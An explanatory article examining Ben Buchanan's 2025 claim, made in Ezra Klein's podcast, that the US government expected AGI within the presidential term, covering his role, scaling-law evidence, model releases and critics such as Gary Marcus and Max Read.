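# Ben Buchanan's 2025 claim that the US government expected AGI within years

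## Who Ben Buchanan is and where AI stood in early 2025

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) who served as President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025. On 4 March 2025, about six weeks after he left the White House, The New York Times published columnist Ezra Klein's interview with him. Buchanan told Klein that very capable AI would probably arrive during the presidential term that had just begun, and that the Biden White House had been preparing for it. The interview focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Buchanan defined as a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do.

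Skeptics answered that the US government had believed the AI companies' hype. Other critics took the forecast at face value and asked why the government had done so little if it believed this. The strength of both criticisms depends partly on how Buchanan came to his view of AI and how much of the government's policy he could decide.

### From cybersecurity to the White House

Buchanan came to AI through the study of hacking. He holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London, and his books *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020) are about cyber conflict between states. He ran the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. According to his CSET staff profile, he wrote there about an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that policymakers gave the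 first two enormous attention and often overlooked the third.

In a late 2025 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs. Researchers were then finding that models improved consistently as the computing power behind them grew. He conceded that he could not have proved AI's importance to international affairs to anyone when he entered government in 2021, but he had formed the view as an academic, well before ChatGPT brought AI to public attention.

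Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the White House in 2021 and then hired Buchanan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Critics later attacked this arrangement because of who funded CSET.

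Buchanan stayed for all four years of the administration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Ben Buchanan*, lists him as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. He became special adviser in June 2023, though in October 2023 the White House science office still listed him as assistant director for cybersecurity and AI (OSTP, 2023). His post as adviser ended in January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). He then became an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

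### What the adviser could and could not decide

Buchanan's biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*, describes him as "responsible for coordinating the Biden Administration actions on AI". In June 2024, a podcast host asked him in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) what his first year in the post had produced. He named voluntary commitments from 15 companies, the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023, and agreements at the G-7 and the United Nations.

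Buchanan's influence came largely from working in the office of the White House chief of staff, where he could draw on the chief of staff's power. He gave an example in December 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in the event transcribed as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). AI companies needed more electricity for their data centers, so the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council called in the heads of AI companies, chipmakers, data-center builders and utilities to find the bottlenecks. The White House then pressed agencies to process permits faster. Buchanan remarked that government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something.

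Other people held the formal authority. Section 12 of the 2023 executive order set up a White House AI Council, chaired by the deputy chief of staff for policy, to coordinate the agencies. Its 28 listed members included the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but not the special adviser on AI.

The decision to restrict sales of advanced chips to China followed the same pattern. Buchanan and a handful of colleagues argued for the restrictions, the agencies debated them, and the president and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, decided. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his own view "was always maximalist", and that someone in Sullivan's job has to balance concerns that Buchanan did not. He also recalled a meeting in which someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and pointed out that they were there for the practice.

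He also could not give orders to the companies. In the 2024 podcast, he explained that the White House had no legal authority to make AI developers disclose their training data to the public, and said the limits of what the government could compel were "ultimately a congressional question". The government could demand safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a law written for wartime, but that power belonged to a bureau of the Commerce Department. "We have very little control over what companies put out," he said at CSIS six months later.

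Buchanan's role and views affect how to read his statements about what "the government" expected. He had a better view of the White House's AI work than almost anyone, but he was also one of the most convinced people there, and officials could approve a measure without sharing his forecast. When his host at CSIS asked whether the administration had been thinking about ever more capable general-purpose models in 2022, Buchanan answered for himself and declined to speak for his colleagues.

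### The vocabulary of the debate

Arguments about AI forecasts often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by the same term, most of all "AGI". Under Buchanan's definition, a single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a bank's software, plan a school timetable and do almost any other mental work on request. The definition leaves some things open, chiefly whether the system must match an average person or an expert, and how many exceptions "almost any" allows. Others use a different test. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had long pictured AGI as able to produce "novel scientific research". A system that could do this in mathematics might still not meet Buchanan's definition.

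*Transformative AI* means AI that has very large effects on the economy and society, whether or not it matches humans at every task. Software that took over most of a country's bookkeeping and customer service would qualify even if it could not teach a class of ten-year-olds. An AGI system might also not be transformative at first, since a company could have one for some time before it changed much outside the company.

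A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the new administration that it expected "powerful AI" in 2026 or 2027, and likened such AI to a country of geniuses in a data center. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted that both years fell within the president's term.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one in February 2025 but had long stopped being one by the end of 2026. A frontier model is not necessarily AGI. At CSIS in December 2024, Buchanan talked about the value of large general-purpose systems to national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

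*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a company runs the same chips equally hard for two months instead of one, it uses about twice the training compute.

*Scaling* means improving models by training them with more compute and data. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, which it released on 27 February 2025, as an example. Outside experts guessed that the model had 4 or 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), against perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, an article in Fortune. The case for expecting steady progress from scaling rests on "scaling laws", which Kahn rightly calls empirical observations rather than laws of physics. He also writes that improvement is directly proportional to size, data and compute, and that is too generous. In the usual form the relation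 is a power law:

L = k × C^(−a)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the training compute, k is a constant and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent reduction requires another tenfold increase. Progress of this kind is predictable and gets very expensive. The formula covers only prediction error, not the value of L at which a model will be able to do an accountant's job, so a forecast of AGI needs a further argument linking the two.

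### One task: writing a research report

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, a month before the interview. A user types a question, and the system searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, reads what it finds, tries another approach when a search fails, and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI built it on a version of its o3 model and trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on tasks that required a web browser and a programming tool. The company advertised reports "at the level of a research analyst".

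Some evidence supported the claim. In one of OpenAI's examples, a chemist asked for an account of how gas mixtures dissolve in glassy polymers, including the equations and the weaknesses of the standard model. The system produced one, and OpenAI estimated that this saved four hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions across over 100 subjects, the model behind Deep Research answered 26.6 percent correctly using browsing and programming tools. OpenAI's earlier o1 had scored 9.1 percent. The new score was a record at the time, but later models have scored far higher.

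The tool had faults that a careful analyst would not get away with for long. ScienceAlert quoted OpenAI's own warning that it "can sometimes hallucinate facts" and draw wrong inferences, and mentioned journalists who had found that it missed key details and struggled with recent information. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, liked the tool and got some great results from it, but he worried about omissions. A reader can catch most invented facts by checking the references, but can't tell from a polished report that the searches missed a crucial document.

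Even if OpenAI had fixed all of these faults, Deep Research would still have fallen well short of AGI in Buchanan's sense, because writing the report is only part of an analyst's job. The analyst also calls someone who knows the field, works out that the client has asked the wrong question, remembers what went wrong with last year's report, and can move to a different department and learn its work. A system that does one valuable task at a professional level in minutes is very capable, but AGI in Buchanan's sense would have to do "almost any cognitive task." In early 2025, people who were impressed by the narrower ability and people who were waiting for the broader one could look at the same product and disagree about how near AGI was.

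### January to March 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research after a Chinese start-up, DeepSeek, released R1 in January. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which learns through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of its ability comes from the computing power it uses while answering. OpenAI's o1 had been the best-known model of this type. On Humanity's Last Exam, R1 scored 9.4 percent and o1 scored 9.1, although R1 took only the questions without images, so the figures are not strictly comparable. R1's performance was close enough to o1's to make people doubt the American lead, and the International Business Times' *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* treated Deep Research as OpenAI's next move after R1's release.

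GPT-4.5 followed five days before the interview appeared, and its reception was mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first AI that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called it "a nothing burger". Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5 and had settled for a smaller number when the expected leap did not come. It also cost between 15 and 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was already selling. The company published these scores, in percent, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025):

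| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high), a reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every line, so scaling had not stopped working. But a reasoning model beat GPT-4.5 on three of the five lines, with a 50-point lead in mathematics. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) treated the release as a sign of diminishing returns and cited a December 2024 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because there is only one internet to train on.

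That week, anyone who had expected AGI from larger training runs alone had reason to lengthen their timeline, though someone following the reasoning models could reasonably have shortened theirs. Competition problems suit learning by trial and error because a computer can check the answers, and it was unclear how far the reasoning models' gains would carry over to work that can't be checked this way. Kahn thought the scaling laws that OpenAI claimed for reasoning models were less well established than the old ones.

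The February releases came out after the Biden White House had left office, so they could not have influenced what it believed. They did shape how people heard Buchanan's claim in March.

The new administration had not yet settled its own AI policy. President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order when he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to write an action plan within 180 days (by 22 July), and to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of that policy. The new order contains no forecast of what AI would be able to do, or when.

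In February, Vice President JD Vance rejected the language of AI safety in a speech at a summit in Paris, but the Center for AI Safety observed that the administration had by then stated few actual positions. The plan drew more than 8,000 comments before the 15 March deadline. Buchanan told Klein that he read the order as a way to give the new team time to work out its policies. When the interview appeared, 40 of the 180 days had passed.

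## What Buchanan said and the argument behind it

The Times released the interview as an episode of Klein's podcast, titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In it, Klein said AGI would arrive in two to three years. Buchanan was more cautious than the title and gave a later end date than Klein, but later discussion often treated the three claims as one.

### Title, host and guest

The title is the boldest of the three claims. Knowing that AGI is coming requires being right about it and having good grounds, and Buchanan is one former adviser, not the government as a whole. He has since described the government's knowledge of AI very differently. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, wrote that the government is not inventing AI and "knows worryingly little" about it (Buchanan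 and Collins, 2025). They were writing about technical expertise in the agencies, not forecasts, but officials who struggle to understand today's systems are badly placed to know when AGI will arrive.

The "government" in the title can't easily mean the Trump administration either. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, in spring 2026, Buchanan said that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, had reported that his colleagues in the administration did not believe in a world of very powerful AI systems.

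The New York Times' podcast blurb, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, opens with the unqualified statement that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years". Klein then attributes this to people in AI labs, researchers and former White House officials who had been calling him, and adds that they expected it during Trump's term. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him, so his appearance on the show did not independently confirm what Klein had heard from former officials.

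The blurb also sets a higher bar for AGI. It describes a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", while Buchanan's definition requires only that the system can do those tasks. Software that drafted contracts about as well as an ordinary lawyer would meet Buchanan's definition for that task but not the blurb's.

In the critical essay *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus quotes Klein as telling Buchanan that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history "is landing in a two- to three-year time frame". Two to three years from the interview is March 2027 to March 2028. *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the writer Max Read, attributes the timeline to Klein's sources, quoting Klein as saying that "person after person" from AI labs and government had told him "It's really about to happen". Klein was summarizing many conversations, so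 Buchanan should not be held responsible for the timeline.

Buchanan himself thought it likely that very capable AI would arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, paraphrased this more loosely in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, writing that Buchanan believed transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

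| Whose claim | What would arrive | By when | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode title | AGI | No date | "Knows" |
| Klein | Perhaps the most transformative technology in history | March 2027 to March 2028 | Flat statement |
| Buchanan | Very capable AI | January 2029 | Likely |
| Buchanan, in Lee's paraphrase | Transformative AI | End of the decade | Likely |

Anyone who treats Klein's number as Buchanan's takes between 10 and 22 months off the January 2029 deadline.

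Buchanan's commitment to AGI in the full sense is less clear. He supplied the definition, and Marcus heard him "basically endorsing" near-term AGI as a real possibility throughout the interview. But when Buchanan explained why the technology mattered, he spoke of the capabilities that would follow from "getting to A.G.I. or transformative A.I." His case for taking AI seriously works for either. If AI transforms office work by January 2029 but doesn't meet his definition of AGI, Buchanan could fairly say that he was right. That makes his forecast more defensible than Klein's, but harder to test.

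### The lines on the graph

Put in order, Buchanan's argument runs like this:

1. AI has been improving along steady trends, and the trends will continue.
2. An adviser in the White House could see this without having a company's reasons to promote it.
3. The resulting systems will add greatly to a country's economic, military and intelligence power.
4. The United States therefore has to lead in AI and prepare for its effects.

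Marcus quotes Buchanan as saying that a person can reasonably "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology is "coming pretty soon". Buchanan does not say which graph he means in the passages Marcus quotes. He could have meant growing training compute, models' falling prediction errors or their rising test scores, which would support quite different conclusions.

His other interviews suggest that he was thinking mainly of compute. On the podcast Practical AI in 2026, he called OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws one of the most important in the history of AI, and summarized it as finding that more computing power produces a more powerful system. He told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months after the paper, had given him further evidence that large investments would produce more capable systems. He said the scaling laws had held for the five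 years since.

This is real evidence, but it doesn't fully support the words "more powerful", because the scaling laws cover only a model's prediction error. Test scores are a closer measure of useful work, but the scores from February 2025 were mixed.

Marcus complained that Klein and Buchanan never discussed the contrary evidence. His examples included press reports that the OpenAI project behind GPT-4.5 was late and disappointing, and comments in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to concede diminishing returns from scaling. He also mentioned Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was 15 times the size of its predecessor and, in his view, generally seen as a letdown.

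Marcus also had a more basic objection to drawing lines. He argued that AGI requires several abilities that current models lack:

- applying an abstract rule to new cases, however unlike the training examples they are
- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individual things and their properties without making facts up
- understanding complicated sentence structure

Marcus had published the same list in 2001 and thought nobody had since found a principled solution to any item on it. He illustrated the first item with multiplication. OpenAI's o1-mini could multiply short numbers but failed on numbers of about 20 digits, although the same rule applies to both. A model that has learned the rule should take longer on longer numbers but still get them right. On this view, rising test scores are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a model can improve at familiar problems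 for years without acquiring the missing ability. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero".

The central question is whether more compute and more reinforcement learning will produce these abilities gradually, or whether each needs an invention that nobody has made yet. "Draw the lines on the graph" assumes gradual progress, and Buchanan is not quoted defending that assumption. But Marcus was arguing against AGI arriving within Klein's window, which closes in March 2028, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect transformative AI by the end of the decade. Marcus allowed that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks.

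### The view from the White House

Klein made the point about Buchanan's independence most plainly. The blogger Doug Belshaw, in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, quotes Klein as saying that Buchanan "is not a guy working for an A.I. lab", and so the labs were not paying Buchanan to say that the technology was coming.

This removes one reason to discount Buchanan's forecast but adds little reason to believe it, because a disinterested person looking at the same public charts as everyone else has no extra information. The argument is much stronger if White House officials had access to information that outsiders did not.

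The 2023 executive order required companies to give the government, before release, what Buchanan described on the Washington AI Network podcast in June 2024 as "much more detailed safety testing information" than they published. An official with those results might learn what a model could do somewhat earlier than the public. But Buchanan also said he was sure that "no company is telling the government everything". On Practical AI, he explained that the government had known nuclear and space technology from the inside because it paid for the work, and that it had no such knowledge of modern AI. In the passages that Marcus and Belshaw quote, he bases his forecast on public trends that he had followed closely for years, and does not appeal to secret intelligence or an unreleased model.

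Klein's point about Buchanan's independence in March 2025 also doesn't apply to what Buchanan has said since. By the time the Foreign Affairs essay appeared in late 2025, he was advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which he disclosed in the essay.

### What the technology would be worth

Buchanan told Klein that "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" would follow from AGI or transformative AI, and that staying ahead was fundamental to US national security. Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously, but thought the interview had too few detailed scenarios. He asked whether a six-month lead would bring a permanent advantage through some undefeatable weapon, or "just a modest uptick in GDP". Rivals had recently copied new models almost immediately, and he saw no reason for that to stop.

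Buchanan was more concrete about surveillance. Belshaw reproduces a passage in which Buchanan cites a saying found in both Russian and Chinese, "Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away". Even in harsh autocracies, people used to have some privacy because the state could not watch everyone in a large country. A government that used AI to read every message and track every face would not need millions of informers. Buchanan found this prospect terrifying.

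He was also worried about democracies. People have sometimes got bad laws changed by breaking them, and they might no longer be able to if machines caught every offense. The Biden White House had asked the Justice Department to draw up principles for AI in criminal justice. Buchanan saw some advantage in a machine that treats similar cases the same way, but also a serious danger that it would be biased or encroach on people's rights.

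All of this can happen without AGI. A state could run an oppressive surveillance system on software that recognizes faces and sorts messages but can't write a competent legal brief. Buchanan's most developed example therefore supports his concern about transformative AI better than it supports any forecast of AGI.

Buchanan later gave a fuller account of the military side, which partly answers Marcus. Hackers break into computers by finding weaknesses in software, so an AI system that finds them quickly helps spies get into foreign networks and helps defenders repair their own. But he told ChinaTalk that having the best models would not be enough. Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany had worked out how to use it by the Second. He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them in national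 security, and said that America could build the best models and still fall behind. In his view, a lead only gives a country time, and a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". So Marcus's six-month lead might be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how the government used it.

### Leading and preparing

Buchanan concluded from this that America had a "fundamental role" that it "cannot abdicate". Marcus agreed with him on this point. Buchanan argued on Practical AI that an American lead would make AI safer as well as serve American power. In his view, the United States and China each have a reason to skip safety work and release systems early if they are close, but democracies with a large lead could use some of it for testing. His argument depends on China not responding to a widening gap by skipping even more safety work, and he did not say why it wouldn't.

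His model for preparation was the American railroad, which private companies also built. On Practical AI he recalled that early trains killed thousands of people. Some had no air brakes, the couplings between cars failed, and track widths varied from place to place. Over several decades government and industry settled on common standards, and trains became faster as well as safer. Marcus thought Buchanan made this point very well in the Klein interview. The railroad is a good counterexample to the assumption that safety rules must slow a technology down. It is less helpful on timing, because the railroads had decades to develop their rules and Buchanan's forecast allowed less than four years.

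Near the end of the interview, Buchanan asked for "intellectual humility" and said that a person could expect AGI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended the administration's modest policy on similar grounds.

Marcus first took the remark as doubt about the timeline and praised Buchanan for it. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do, and Marcus added an update conceding that Klein might well be right. The wording favors Klein's reading, since Buchanan said without qualification that the technology was "coming pretty soon" and admitted only to lacking a plan.

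Marcus and Buchanan also disagree about whether the policies depend on the forecast. Marcus wrote that measures such as chip export controls and heavy spending on infrastructure "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh". Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", since China could also use the chips for work on nuclear weapons and codes. If he is right, a reader can support the controls and still reject the forecast, and the controls are weak evidence that the officials who approved them expected AGI.

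### What he had said in office

Buchanan had sounded more guarded eight months before the Klein interview, while he was still special adviser. On 19 June 2024, Tammy Haddad, host of the Washington AI Network podcast, asked him whether he was feeling the pressure. He replied that the pace of change was both the "most exciting" and the "scariest" thing about AI. He also said that President Biden and his staff had recognized very early that they couldn't move at the usual speed of government.

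He never mentions AGI in the interview and gives no date by which AI would reach any level of ability. The deadlines he talks about are for government documents, such as testing guidance due in July.

He had several chances to say more. When Haddad asked whether AI systems would ever stop making things up, he said companies had made progress but had "a substantial way to go". When she brought up people who say AI will end the world, he talked about Elon Musk's visit to the White House and the need for companies to develop AI safely. He was optimistic about research into how the systems work internally, and said results from Anthropic and OpenAI had given him much more hope. Near the end he said the administration was trying to make AI "live up to the lofty claims that are sometimes given to it". He seemed to be keeping some distance from the industry's predictions.

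The difference has at least two possible explanations. Buchanan may have been guarded in June, because a presidential adviser who predicted AGI on a podcast would have made news and committed the White House to his view. He joked to Haddad about the White House lawyer on his shoulder. He may also have become more confident afterwards, since OpenAI did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024. Both explanations are consistent with the June interview and with his remark at CSIS that December about the value of systems that fall short of general intelligence. His account to Klein of what he and his colleagues privately expected in 2024 is a recollection, which the June interview neither confirms nor contradicts.

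### What he has said since

Buchanan still thinks AI is heading in the direction he forecast, and he has found stronger evidence for this. But he does not repeat the deadline, or give any other date for AGI, in the Foreign Affairs essay or in either of his ChinaTalk interviews.

The essay is more conditional than the Klein interview. Buchanan and Collins wrote that AI was progressing rapidly "along an unpredictable path" and that officials would have to make major decisions under "exceptionally tight timelines". They treated mass automation as a possibility, writing that if AI took over a large share of human work, the government might have to pay for retraining or help restructure the economy.

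They also added a condition to the argument from trends. Further American progress, they argued, now depended on things that only the government could provide or make possible, above all electricity. They cited an estimate by Anthropic that AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Without more electricity, they wrote, the build-out would stall. This is a more careful claim than the one Buchanan made to Klein, because it makes continued progress depend on building new power plants.

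In the ChinaTalk interview of late 2025, he said that he saw no sign of AI progress slowing and that it was, if anything, speeding up. His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to do matrix multiplication, an operation central to AI training. He took this as the best evidence so far that AI could help build the next generation of AI. He gave the example while answering a question about what students should write their doctoral theses on, and he proposed "just how good AI is going to get and when". That choice of topic suggests he did not regard AGI by January 2029 as settled. He also said that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to give up its lead in AI. This does not retract the forecast he gave Klein, because superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI.

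Buchanan became more emphatic in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that people had missed for 27 years. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that people like him had long argued that AI would become very good "faster than people think". He said the Biden team had tried to keep democracies ahead in AI partly because it had "high conviction that things like Mythos were coming". Anthropic had not built the model specially for hacking, and Buchanan generalized from it, expecting something similar in biology before long, though he gave no date.

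Mythos is better evidence than an unnamed graph because it is a general-purpose model doing difficult expert work, but it falls well short of showing that AI can do almost any cognitive task. Buchanan was also recalling the team's conviction afterward, and he was talking about a product of a company he advises. The show disclosed the connection, and he called himself biased. His statement on Practical AI that everything since he left the White House had "only confirmed" the trajectory is weaker evidence. He described a trajectory toward one of the most significant technologies in history, and it is hard to think of a plausible event that would have counted against that.

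In May 2026, Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Buchanan wrote in a New York Times op-ed, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), that AI already "poses immediate risks to national security" and that Washington "lacks urgency". According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models. In June 2024, Buchanan had presented the companies' voluntary commitments and the reporting rules in Biden's order as the administration's main tools.

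## Did the expectation come from the AI companies?

Many of the people who shared Buchanan's expectation stood to make money from it. AI companies were asking investors to fund systems far better than the ones they were selling, and investors who believed AGI was close had more reason to agree. Critics concluded that the US government had got its forecast from these companies, and that Klein had then mistaken the companies' view for the officials' own conclusion.

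### From sales pitch to official view

Marcus had argued in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* that the AI industry has a vested interest in making people think AGI is imminent, since its "lavish valuations" would be hard to justify otherwise. He also thought the industry had fooled a lot of people in government who aren't technical experts.

The expectation could have come from the companies without anyone lying. Researchers who think AGI is near are more likely than others to join a company that is trying to build it, and once they own shares they have little reason to look for counterarguments. They tell officials what they believe. The officials can't check the forecast, so they defer to the experts and repeat it to journalists. A journalist who hears the same forecast from companies and from government may then mistake it for two independent opinions.

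Klein's reliance on callers from the labs and from government fits this pattern fairly well. Marcus complained that Klein gave almost no reason for being convinced apart from these calls and one good experience with Deep Research. The callers were not a fair sample, because someone who thinks AGI is about to arrive has an urgent reason to contact a columnist, unlike someone who thinks it is 30 years away.

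The belief had spread. When Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested that policymakers were not considering near-term AGI, Marcus listed people who were, including Buchanan, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several New York Times journalists. He added that the British and US governments had both set up research centers largely on that premise. But Marcus did not trace how these people had come to their view, and Buchanan later gave a different account of the American center. He told ChinaTalk that the administration created bodies like the AI Safety Institute because the companies wanted help with biological risks, which the government knew more about than they did. If so, the companies did prompt the government to act, but by asking for expertise in biology.

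Marcus also pointed to the industry's long history of overpromising. After more than a decade of promises, most of the United States still had no working driverless cars, and Humane's wearable assistant, the AI Pin, had flopped. These failures are good reasons to discount technology companies' predictions in general, but weaker reasons to discount predictions about language models, because the earlier promises mostly came from different people and concerned different products.

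His point about officials' lack of expertise holds for most of the government. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, a 2024 press release, reported that agencies had hired 150 people into AI roles by that April. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government probably hired more than a thousand over 2023 and 2024, but even that is small for a government of this size. Buchanan himself, though, is a poor example of a bamboozled official. The host of his December 2024 event at CSIS recalled that Buchanan had written "Machine Learning for Policymakers" and dozens of other papers before he entered government.

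Buchanan said his strength was understanding AI well enough to explain it to the president, Jake Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had many other responsibilities. Someone from Anthropic, he said, could go "much, much deeper" into the technical detail. So Marcus's charge fits Buchanan's superiors better than it fits Buchanan. They had to rely on him, so whether the expectation came from the AI companies depends a good deal on how independent he was of them.

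The companies also have differing interests, which the charge overlooks. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed the Biden export controls, while Anthropic, which builds models, wanted Trump to keep them. Some critics make the opposite charge, that the companies exaggerate AI's dangers. In October 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that policymakers were underestimating the dangers. Clark called the criticism perplexing.

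Marcus says companies promise AGI to attract investors, while Sacks says one of them warns about AI to get rules that would burden its rivals. Both motives may be real, but together they could explain almost any statement a company makes about the future of AI, so pointing to a motive does not help much in deciding which statements are false.

### What "AGI" commits anyone to

Max Read made a different case in his newsletter the week of the interview, objecting to the word "AGI" and to trusting insiders about timing. He still thought AI had become much more reliable since 2022, and he used it himself to clean up audio transcriptions.

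Read wrote that insiders had been whispering for years that a breakthrough was close, and that at some point people had to admit that even the smartest of them had little credibility on timelines. This sounds right, but he named no dated forecast that an insider had got wrong. The prediction he mocked most was that AI would wipe out the bottom third of performers in computer jobs within 24 months, and he attributed it to self-promoters on social media. His second objection, that nobody can say what would count as AGI, also weakens his first, because it would make the insiders' record of predicting AGI impossible to score.

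Read's second objection, which is the stronger one, was that people talk about AGI as if it were a well-understood technical benchmark, when it has no universal test or widely accepted definition. Someone who says that AGI is coming soon might mean that a superintelligence is about to appear, that computers will take over office work, or only that AI companies will stop losing money. Buchanan had called his own definition "canonical", but this did not persuade Read. He doubted that a proper test was possible, because he regards general intelligence as a social and cultural idea whose meaning changes, not as something that can be measured.

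Buchanan's definition is vague at the edges, but it still rules a lot out. A system that can write a good report but can't learn a new job over several months does not meet it, however many exceptions "almost any" allows. So the forecast could turn out clearly wrong, though people might argue for years about whether it had turned out right. That asymmetry favors the forecaster, so it is fair to ask anyone who predicts AGI to name particular tasks as well.

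Read's best-known example of a precise definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The Information had reported that, under the contract, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "capability" to earn about $100 billion, the most that its early investors were entitled to. OpenAI's board could declare, at its "reasonable discretion", that this had happened. Read told CJR that the declaration would let OpenAI end its relationship with Microsoft, and that journalists who treated AGI as real were therefore doing Altman a big favor.

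The contract is strange, but it supports Read's point less well than he thought, because a newspaper column can do little to show that a system is capable of earning $100 billion. He described a more ordinary benefit to CJR that is easier to believe, which is that a journalist who implies the economy is about to be transformed helps AI companies raise money.

Read was most worried about how the word "AGI" affects people's thinking. AI develops gradually, and companies, laws and customs shape its effects along the way. The word leads people to imagine a single future moment instead, before which they can only prepare and after which they will no longer be in control. He urged journalists to drop the term, and said they could do so without denying that AI is powerful. Buchanan could easily accept much of this advice, since his case for taking AI seriously doesn't need the word, but Klein and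 whoever wrote the episode's title would find it hardest to follow.

### What the prospect of AGI pushes aside

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, applied this worry about a single future moment to policy. It argued that because the AGI race seems to have its own momentum, governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect their citizens. Yet the same governments actively help the companies when they need it. AI Now called the United States a "chief enabler" of the industry under both Biden and Trump, and cited the Klein interview as part of its evidence.

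AI Now illustrates this with an argument it attributes to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt had said that people are not organized well enough to solve climate change, a view that easily leads to building more data centers in the hope that AGI will solve it. An undefined future benefit can outweigh any present harm in this way, because nobody can say how large the benefit is. AI Now thinks this reasoning also changes who gets a say. Nurses know a lot about whether an AI tool belongs on their ward, but in a debate about AGI the engineers become the experts and nurses are treated as people the technology will affect.

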